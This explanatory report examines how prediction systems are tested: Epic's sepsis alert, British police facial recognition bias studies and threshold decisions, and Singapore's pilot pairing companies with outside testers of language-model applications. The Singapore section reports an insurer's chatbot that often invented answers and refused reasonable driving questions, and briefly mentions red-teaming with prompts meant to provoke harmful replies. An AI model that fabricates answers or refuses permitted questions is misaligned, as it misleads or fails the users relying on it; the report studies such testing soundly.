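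Epic could not have done most of this work itself. It can measure how well its model ranks patients at the hospitals that share data with it. But whether the alert is useful at a particular hospital depends on how quickly the laboratory there returns a blood count, how early the doctors order a lactate test and how many false alarms the nurses can handle. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals nevertheless use such tools without testing them locally. In an editorial accompanying the 2021 study, a group from the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists to do this testing. They warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models without the developer's help.

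### Accuracy and patients' outcomes

Hospitals buy a sepsis alert to save lives, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether it does. Wong and colleagues say they did not design their study to detect an effect on deaths. An accurate alert is useless if the doctor already knew the patient had sepsis, or if nobody responds. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026.

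A model's accuracy can even rise when its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would help most. Without radiotherapy they die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUROC goes up.

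With sepsis, the more usual danger is that a useful alert looks inaccurate. If an alert leads a nurse to act early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, so the model may look worse as the hospital's response improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove for a simplified case, with two groups of patients and one treatment, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to anyone's outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes the same difficulty in routine monitoring, where clinicians who act on a prediction change the labels later used to judge it. A hospital that retires its alert as soon as the accuracy falls could therefore be discarding an alert that works.

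There is little direct evidence of how this model affects patients' outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite another, by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. That study compared patients before and after the alert was introduced and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the alert made staff look harder for sepsis, they would have found milder cases, and the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if treatment had not improved. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which sepsis deaths were 4% lower with Epic's system.

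Results for other alerts are more encouraging. In *Digital Sepsis Alert*, ARC Northwest London, the research group behind a programme in London hospitals, reports a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a different Epic model, which predicts general deterioration. Its alert summoned the rapid response team automatically, and fewer inpatients died. In both cases the hospitals also changed how staff responded, so the benefit may owe as much to the response as to the prediction. To find out what an alert contributes, a hospital would have to compare similar wards with and without it, preferably chosen at random, and count deaths among all patients, not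 only those with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis.

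## British police commission tests of facial recognition

British police forces have a legal duty to look for bias in facial recognition software. The Court of Appeal set out this duty in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force over cameras that scanned Christmas shoppers in Cardiff and, three months later, protesters outside an arms fair. The court ruled that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also ruled that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

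The Court of Appeal found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges thought understandable, but the force still had its own duty, which it could not delegate. A lower court had been reassured that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted. The Court of Appeal was not, partly because people also misidentify faces.

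London's Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019, according to *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (Fussey and Murray, 2023). The force published no evaluation of racial or gender bias beforehand, according to *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2022). After the judgment, both forces had their software tested, and other forces that wanted the technology knew they would need evidence.

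### Watchlists, thresholds and error rates

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software scores how closely each passing face resembles each photograph. If the best score reaches the match threshold, officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Essex Police uses a threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100, but the same number can mean something quite different in another company's software.

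*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory [NPL], 2026) defines the two rates that testers use. Both are based on passes, meaning occasions when someone walks past the cameras. The true positive identification rate, which corresponds to a sepsis model's sensitivity, is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that produce a correct alert. The false positive identification rate is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert.

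Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The false positive rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with every photograph on it. As long as the rate is small, it grows roughly in proportion:

FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

Here N is the number of photographs, T is the threshold and c is how many times longer the new watchlist is. If the false positive rate is 0.17% with 180,000 photographs, it is therefore about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800.

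The College of Policing, which writes national guidance, suggests that the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. This limit is lenient. On one day in October 2024, Essex Police scanned 39,401 faces in Southend and had one false alert, though it could have had 39 and still met the limit.

### What Essex Police knew at the start

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. In *Equality impact assessment*, Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings (2026) listed the evidence the force had on bias. There was no national standard, so the force had asked the supplier for independent test results. Jennings also authorises the deployments, so he was partly assessing his own decisions.

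Corsight supplied figures, which it attributed to NIST, for how often the software wrongly judges two photographs to be of the same person. This false match rate was 0.0010 for white men, 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The difference between the highest and lowest rates, or "bias differential", was 0.0006, which Corsight said was the smallest of any algorithm tested. Corsight also cited a US Department of Homeland Security trial in which its software identified 99.8% of people correctly.

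The rate for Black women was more than twice that for white women, but subtracting one from the other makes the gap look negligible because all four rates are tiny. The setting was also far too lenient for street use. At 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons, each passer-by would falsely match an average of two people on a watchlist of 2,000, which is about Essex's usual length. The force has to use a much stricter setting, and these figures don't show how the groups compare at that setting. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that NIST held no information to support the figures or the claim about lowest bias.

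In an earlier version of its assessment, the force promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across groups, but that number came from the NPL's test of a different product, made by NEC, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

Essex Police ran its own trial in July 2024, using officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The trial recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force then chose 55 to be cautious. Essex had therefore done more than South Wales Police had before the Bridges case, but it still had no independent test of this software on a street.

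The false alert in Southend led to an informal test. Jennings reports that staff replayed the day's footage against the same watchlist with the threshold at 40. The software picked out nine people, including the five from the live alerts. The other four also appeared to be on the watchlist, though staff could not be certain. If they were, at least eight wanted people had walked past and the live system had recognised only four of them. Jennings took this to mean that nothing was wrong with the software, but it was also an early sign of how many people the system was missing.

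### Two tests with different results

Records of live use can't show how many wanted people a system misses, because nobody knows who walked past unrecognised. To measure that, testers need people whose identity they know. Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to run such a test, and the NPL ran another for national policing bodies.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live cameras on police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Footage from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022, replayed through the software |
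| Participants | 188 paid actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Recorded passes | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Correct alerts at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| False alerts | Six, four of them for Black participants | Seven at threshold 55, from three people |
| Difference in correct alerts | About 10 points higher for Black than for white participants | 94% for Black men, 86% for white men |
| Researchers' verdict on that difference | Statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

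The gap between 51% and 89% is too large to be due to chance. The NPL tested the software in favourable conditions. It photographed participants to police custody standards, without glasses, on the day they walked past the cameras. It asked them not to look down at their phones, and all five days were bright and sunny. Even so, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. A February day in Chelmsford could well have been harder for the software. The way Essex set up its cameras may also have mattered, and the software versions may have differed.

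For Essex, the Cambridge figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from the force's own cameras in its own county. It is also consistent with the result from the replayed Southend footage, where the system recognised at most about half. The NPL's test is better for comparing products, because the NPL had run NEC's software on the same footage, and for studying false alerts. These are so rare in ordinary use that the NPL used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs to produce enough to count.

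Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory group, told the force not to ignore either study and suggested asking the two teams to work out together why they disagreed. This was sensible because the explanation could have shown the force how to recognise more people without changing the threshold. Essex Police wrote in *Live Facial Recognition*, its public account of May 2026, that both studies showed the algorithm "performs at a high level", but it gave neither percentage and did not explain why they differed.

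### False alerts by group

The table shows the NPL's false positive rates with the watchlist of 180,000, along with the overall rate of correct alerts.

| | Threshold 55 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 45 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.83% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 0.20% | 0.59% | 1.76% | 3.14% |
| Asian women | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 0.22% | 0.44% | 0.67% | 2.00% |
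| White women | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.24% |
| White men | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0.35% |
| Correct alerts, all participants | 89% | 92% | 94% | 95% |

The differences between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below but not at 55, so the NPL judged the software equitable at 55. But all seven false alerts at 55 came from three people, and a significant difference between six groups is hard to detect with so few events. Black women had the highest rate at every threshold in the table, so the disparity more likely continues at 55 than disappears between 50 and 55.

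The absolute risk at a threshold of 55 is still small. With a watchlist of 1,800 photographs, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 12,000 passes, well within the national limit. The NPL calls a system equitable if any significant difference is inconsequential for the people affected, so its verdict can change with the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the NPL judged the software equitable with 1,800 photographs but not with 18,000.

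The make-up of the watchlist also affects how often people are misidentified, since a person is most likely to be mistaken for someone of the same sex and ethnicity. The NPL's list contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so it can't tell how closely the NPL's rates apply to its own deployments.

Black participants were also overrepresented among the false alerts in Cambridge's results, accounting for four of the six alerts but 536 of the 2,251 observations (24%). The researchers wrote that this was unlikely to be due to chance alone but should be treated as suggestive, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six alerts were independent, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one person set off several of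 them, the evidence is weaker.

### What a small subgroup can show

As an invented example, suppose 40 Black women on a watchlist each walk past a camera once, and the system recognises 20 of them. The observed rate is 50%, and the formula from the parcel company example gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. The margin for the gap between two such groups is about 22 points. The tester would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points.

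Having 40 people walk past ten times each provides less information than having 400 people walk past once, because someone with a poor watchlist photograph may be missed on all ten walks. The NPL therefore calculated a rate for each person and then averaged those rates. In Cambridge's sample, the 24% of observations that were of Black participants would correspond to about 45 people if everyone walked equally often. The size of a 10-point gap is therefore quite uncertain, even if the gap is real.

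Whether a difference is significant also depends on which groups the tester compares. The NPL compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and found no significant difference in correct alerts. But the gap between Black men and white men was 7.8 points, and the NPL's published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 5 points for that pair, so the gap would be significant if only those two groups were compared. This doesn't refute the NPL's finding, because picking the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results makes chance differences look more significant than they are. Part of the gap also arose because more Black participants attended on the day with the best recognition rate. Still, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions about significance suggest, because both found that the software recognised Black men, or Black people generally,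 most often.

### Who is harmed when a system recognises one group better

A facial recognition system can be unfair if it correctly identifies people from one group more often than people from another. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. By Jennings's summary of the Cambridge results, the system will correctly identify about ten more of the Black people. If the police want all 200 for similar offences, about ten more Black suspects than white suspects will face arrest. None of those arrested has been misidentified, and people wanted by a court have no right to be overlooked, but the same law is being enforced more strictly against one group. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, made this point to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and said it warranted further investigation.

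Victims of the white suspects lose out too. Essex's watchlists also include missing people who are at risk. They benefit from being identified, so in their case the harm falls on women and white people, whom the system identifies less often. An operator therefore can't tell whom a difference in correct alerts harms without knowing who is on the list and why.

The NPL generally gives false alerts more weight than missed identifications, because a false alert can lead an officer to stop someone who has done nothing. That is reasonable for an individual passer-by, but here limiting false alerts conflicts with narrowing the racial gap in correct alerts. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 would narrow the gap in correct alerts between Black and white men from 7.8 points to 4.5. But with the NPL's watchlist, it would also raise the false positive rate for Black women from 0.83% to 10.24%, while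 the rate for white women would rise only to 0.24%. According to Jennings, the Cambridge report advised that the force could safely lower the threshold. The NPL's figures suggest that doing so would make the system fairer to people on the watchlist but less fair to everyone else.

Essex Police also reviewed its own records and found no disparity between groups after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. That review can show whether officers treat people differently once the software has flagged them, but not whom the software missed.

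### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. The public found out in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published an audit it had carried out in November 2025.

Jennings gives two reasons for the pause. One is the Cambridge result, which is the only reason the force mentioned in its May 2026 account. The other is a run of three false alerts in nine days:

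| Date in August 2025 | Watchlist photograph | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have refused | Not given |
| 23 | 9 kilobytes, a person of very similar appearance | 55.19 |
| 26 | 216 kilobytes, a missing child in side profile | 75.46 |

To prevent a repeat of the Southend error of October 2024, Corsight reconfigured the software to reject low-resolution photographs. Ten months later, the software accepted a 1.9-kilobyte photograph. Either the fix never fully worked or something undid it, and a routine check with a deliberately low-resolution photograph would have revealed the problem.

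Essex Police (2026) attributed all three alerts to image quality "rather than an error in the algorithm" in its April 2026 procedure. That explanation fits the first alert well but the third poorly. The photograph of the missing child was more than twice the recommended file size. A side view is harder to match, but the new rule rejecting faces less than 100 pixels wide would not necessarily exclude it. No sensible threshold would have stopped the alert either, since no false alert in the NPL's test scored above 61.

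The force also raised the minimum size of a live face from 50 to 60 pixels, and Corsight updated the algorithm. The force again relied on its supplier, which said it had reduced the disparity in correct alerts. Jennings cites no independent retest of the updated version. This omission is serious because a change that reduces the disparity in correct alerts could widen or narrow the disparity in false alerts.

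The ICO's audit examined data protection, so it did not fill the gap. It found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition, Biometric Update reported. The ICO did tell the force to reduce the risks of inaccuracy and bias before resuming, and it recommended that all forces test routinely for bias. In August 2026 it again urged police to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

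Essex asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, to interpret the results. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss too many offenders. A threshold of 51 was possible, but Taylor doubted that 1.7% more identifications were worth 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% figure seems to come from the watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of 2,000 photographs, the increase would be about 1 false alert in 39,000 passes, so the trade-off is less stark than it looks. Black women would still be the subject of most of the extra errors.

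The force kept 55 and resumed in April 2026. By the supplier's count, the cameras then scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is weak evidence that the update reduced false alerts, because the force had recorded only four among 2.6 million faces before the pause. At that rate, a run of 353,000 faces would produce no false alerts more than half the time.

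In its May 2026 account, Essex Police wrote that neither study had found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". The statement is fair about "excessively", because false alerts were rare in both studies, but not about "disproportionately". Cambridge had reported an imbalance that it thought unlikely to be chance alone, and the NPL had found a significant one at lower thresholds.

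### Searches of the Police National Database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime. An investigator uses software to compare a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software returns a list of candidates, which a trained user and then an investigating officer are supposed to check.

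The software, made by Cognitec, is a different product from Essex's live system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it with photographs of the same 401 people and a database of about 180,000 images. When the person was in the database and no threshold was applied, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problem appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, where every candidate is wrong. The table shows how often these searches returned at least one candidate.

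| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Correct matches, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

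The NPL's headline figures are for a threshold of 0.8, at which the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives in the test, but the software then found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

A false match here harms someone with a custody photograph, who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. The NPL also calculated who would come top of the list if probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. With a threshold of 0.7, Black women would have made up 9% of the wrong top candidates, although they made up only 1% of arrests.

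The Home Office wrote that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It would not disclose the threshold the police used, but wrote that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches at that threshold. If that figure comes from the NPL's test, the threshold was about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The real database is also about 100 times bigger than the test database, which would raise false positives at any given threshold.

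### A threshold raised and then lowered

The government commissioned this testing in winter 2023. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police chiefs knew by September 2024 that the system returned more wrong candidates for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

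According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number producing a lead would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The forces had a real argument against the higher threshold, since a match is only a lead that officers should check, and a missed suspect may go on to hurt someone. But the council's figures don't separate correct leads from incorrect ones. If most of the lost leads were incorrect, the higher threshold saved detectives work as well as protecting innocent people.

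In the NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. But the test images were sharp, and a blurred CCTV image may score below 0.9 even against the right photograph, so real searches probably lost many more correct matches. The police could have measured this by taking cases in which other evidence had already identified the suspect, running the searches at both thresholds and counting how many correct matches disappeared. The results might have justified the reversal or supported a compromise such as 0.85.

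The Home Office published the NPL's findings in December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs had learned of the bias. The regulator, the ICO, had learned of it only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office said that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no significant demographic variation at suitable settings, that police had reissued their training, and that people check every match. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

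The inspectorate's findings, reported in November 2026, weaken that defence. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Wilding and Boffey noted that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but an investigator who mistakes a match for proof is unlikely to report a wrongful arrest. In early 2026 journalists revealed that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software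 confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

### Commissioning a test and being bound by it

Essex stopped its deployments after a worrying test, while the police chiefs' council raised a threshold and then lowered it again. The police made both decisions themselves. The equality duty in Bridges governs how a public body makes a decision, not what it decides. A force that has never looked for bias breaks the law, but one that finds bias, considers it properly and carries on may be acting lawfully. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's trials, doubts, however, that a court would accept convenience as a reason for carrying on.

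The NPL set criteria for fairness and compared its results with them, but the police had not committed in advance to act if the software failed. Essex's current procedure has the same weakness. The threshold should "ordinarily" be at or above the level where testers detect no bias, but the authorising officer may lower it if the intelligence case supports this and the officer records the reasons. That could be sensible in a search for a missing child, but it also allows the person who most wants to find someone to set aside the test result.

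A binding arrangement would need a pass mark and a consequence that the police could not change after seeing the results, and someone outside the police who received the results at the same time. The NPL and Cambridge teams made their measurements independently, but the bodies that commissioned them largely controlled what happened next, including how long the public waited for the results. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of such technology in November 2026. Police chiefs will still be able to reverse a safeguard within a month without anyone outside knowing unless the watchdog can see test results promptly and order a force to change a setting, rather than only advise it.

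## Singapore pairs companies with outside testers of their AI applications

In Singapore, a government agency has helped companies find outside testers, whereas British police forces commissioned tests of their own systems and decided for themselves what to do about the results. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had applications built on large language models with 16 specialist testing firms.

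Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users, according to the main report by the AI Verify Foundation. Five served customers or the public, and the rest served staff. In 12 cases, a person reviewed the output as part of the normal workflow.

Some organisations chose their own tester, and the foundation matched the others with one. The company named the risks that worried it, gave the tester access, and supplied documents and expert staff. The tester designed the tests and analysed the results, usually with its own software. Many pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

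The rules required an outside tester and a technical test of the whole application. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, because they mainly wanted to learn how companies choose risks and how testers design tests. Five of the companies had built their applications for other businesses to run, so their testers worked with a developer, not an operator.

### Why an application needs its own tests

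A language model is only one part of an application. The parcel company's chatbot might first search the company's documents and pass the relevant passages to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It might also have filters that block unsuitable questions and answers and a tool for issuing refunds, and an employee might approve large payments.

Each part can fail even if the model is excellent. The search may find last year's refund policy, or a filter meant to block questions about illegal drugs may turn away a customer who has lost a prescription. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes how the same weakness can cause different errors in different settings. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer service chatbot might invent a refund policy. An application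 that can take actions might refund the wrong amount or falsely claim to have paid.

Human review also affects how much harm a chatbot's mistakes cause. If an employee corrects half of them before customers see them, the failure rate from testing the chatbot alone overstates the harm. A tester has to observe the employee to find out whether this happens.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide that grew out of the pilot, distinguishes output testing from component testing. Output testing checks what the application produces without examining its parts. Component testing examines the parts separately or switches one off to see what changes. It can reveal faults that don't show in the output, such as a chatbot retrieving irrelevant documents but still answering correctly. It also requires much more access, which the company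 has to grant.

### Risks, measures, inputs and judges

Every pair had to decide which risks to test, how to measure them, what inputs to use, and who or what would judge the output. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, and other risks depended on how the application was used. Fourtitude, which makes a chatbot for Malaysian public services and utilities, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, while the fact-checking service CheckMate worried that fraudsters would trick its software into calling a scam genuine. Some pairs began with a long standard list of risks and rated each one. Others began by asking what mattered to the company and its users, which was faster, but they might then have to justify the risks they left out.

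Many measures have ambiguous names, which makes choosing one harder. The foundation's report gives the example of "faithfulness" to a source document, which can mean that the source supports the answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the parcel company's chatbot promises refunds within five days and the policy doesn't mention timing, the answer is faithful only in the second sense. A score for summaries can also mislead if it gives every fact equal weight, because one wrong number makes a medical summary useless.

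The pairs tested ten applications with simulated conversations and unusual cases, and nine with data specific to the application. They used red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures) on seven, and ready-made benchmarks on five. Benchmarks worked for general risks such as toxic language, but no public benchmark covers a company's internal documents. The pairs had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data in 13 of the 17 cases.

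The number of inputs determines how rare a failure the tester can expect to find. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. If 50 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. For rare failures, a contributor to the foundation's report wrote that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA repeated the figure. That is far too low. The probability of seeing at least one failure in n independent prompts, when each fails with probability p, is:

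1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is only 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

Human experts are the most trusted judges of output, but they are slow and expensive. Fixed rules are cheap and give the same result every time, so they work well for checking facts that software can compare. In AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025), the testing firm Resaro checked an assistant that summarises suspected money laundering. A language model extracted the amounts, dates and names from each summary, and ordinary code compared them with the correct values. Rules are much less useful for judging whether an answer is polite, complete or culturally offensive.

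### A language model as judge

For such questions, most testers used a second language model as the judge. The tester gives this model the application's answer, a criterion and often the source document, and asks whether the answer meets the criterion. For the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI built a judge that split each answer into claims, looked for a matching source in the airport's documents, and checked each claim against it.

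Language model judges can give different verdicts on the same answer and tend to prefer longer answers, according to IMDA. They may also share the application's blind spots, especially if both use the same underlying model, though the consulting firm PwC wrote in the foundation's report that it had not seen this in its tests. The firm Verify AI found such judges "unreliable without additional safeguards" when it tested an insurer's chatbot (AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025)).

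Testers therefore compare the judge's verdicts with those of people. Guardrails AI adjusted its judges over three or four rounds until they matched criteria it had discussed with the airport, and its staff then reviewed a sample from every topic (AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025)). Verify AI compared its judges with human annotators and favoured those with the most consistent verdicts, although consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

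An invented example shows why a high rate of agreement with experts is not enough. The parcel company's chatbot gives 5,000 answers, and 250 of them (5%) are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the right ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Right answers | 475 | 4,275 | 4,750 |
| Total | 675 | 4,325 | 5,000 |

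The judge is correct about 89.5% of the answers, but it marks 13.5% of them as failures, nearly three times the true rate. As with the sepsis alerts, false alarms outnumber real failures.

The company can correct the figure if experts have measured the judge's sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) on a sample of answers:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

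= (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%

However, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. The corrected failure rate would be 7.6% if the specificity were really 92%, and 2.2% if it were 88%. To measure the specificity to within two percentage points, the experts would have to read about 860 right answers. They could instead ignore the judge and measure the failure rate to within about two points by reading only 400 answers chosen at random.

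The judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. Experts who read only the 675 flagged answers would find 200 of the 250 mistakes, whereas 675 answers chosen at random would contain about 34. The judge's uncorrected figures would also understate an improvement. If a repair reduced the true failure rate from 5% to 2%, the judge's figure would fall only from 13.5% to 11.4%.

### A hospital, a bank and an insurer

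The pairs' workloads varied widely, and the number of test inputs had little to do with the hours they spent.

| Application | Test inputs | Staff hours, both sides | Main judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's report summaries | About 100 reports | About 30 | Fixed rules |
| Bank's draft emails | 20 invented customers, plus further samples | About 620 | Language model, with experts on a subset |
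| Insurer's road safety chatbot | About 160,000 questions | About 46 | Language model, checked against people |
| Money laundering assistant | 400 summaries and 300 questions | About 150 | Fixed rules |

Changi General Hospital had an application that read and summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports, then used US guidelines to recommend when the patient should be examined again. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a general-purpose quality measure and wanted to know whether it could trust that score enough to stop checking every case by hand. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the extracted facts and the recommendation separately. SoftServe compared eight extracted facts, such as the number and size of polyps, with medical experts' answers. It then compared the recommendation with the experts' own,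 and wrote the guidelines as code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts.

Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong. For example, a large polyp may justify an early re-examination by itself, so miscounting the small ones does not change the recommendation. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, and the same mistake could matter for another patient. SoftServe also found that its code omitted some unusual cases, and it did not complete a planned check that the experts' answers were consistent with each other. Some apparent errors could therefore have been faults in the test.

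SoftServe concluded that extracting one fact at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. The comparison may be circular, because the case study's wording suggests that the reference answers came from the one-at-a-time method. The more practical suggestion was to show the sentence each fact came from, so that a doctor could check it immediately. SoftServe also acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture how much such documents vary.

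The bank Standard Chartered tested a tool that drafts investment emails for its relationship managers to send to clients. PwC turned the tool's standing instructions into a checklist and had a language model decide whether each draft met each requirement, such as avoiding promises about returns. Independent experts scored some of the drafts in the same way, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025).

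This is efficient verification but weak validation. If the bank had left an important rule out of the instructions, the checklist would have omitted it too. PwC measured robustness by how similar the drafts were when the tool received the same input repeatedly, so a tool that made the same mistake every time would score well. The bank's staff also generated the drafts, so PwC depended on them to pass on a complete set. PwC wrote that the results revealed "strengths and ambiguities" in the tool, but kept the details confidential.

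The insurer gave its tester, Verify AI, the least access. The insurer's public chatbot answered questions about safe driving from a document of about 200 pages, and Verify AI could see only the final answers. Verify AI generated questions from the document, added others about driving that the document might not cover, and attacked the chatbot with prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It found that the chatbot often made things up, but had trouble working out why because it couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

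Verify AI also found that many answers counted as errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions. A driver who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but may act on a wrong one. Loosening the filters would reduce refusals but could let through more invented advice, so the insurer would need to measure both rates again after any change.

### What the pilot could not establish

The participants were volunteers, and each company chose the risks for its own application. Companies that fear an embarrassing result are less likely to volunteer, so even a full set of results would not have shown how reliable such applications usually are. The pairs also tested only some of the risks they had identified. They spent much of their time deciding what to test, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

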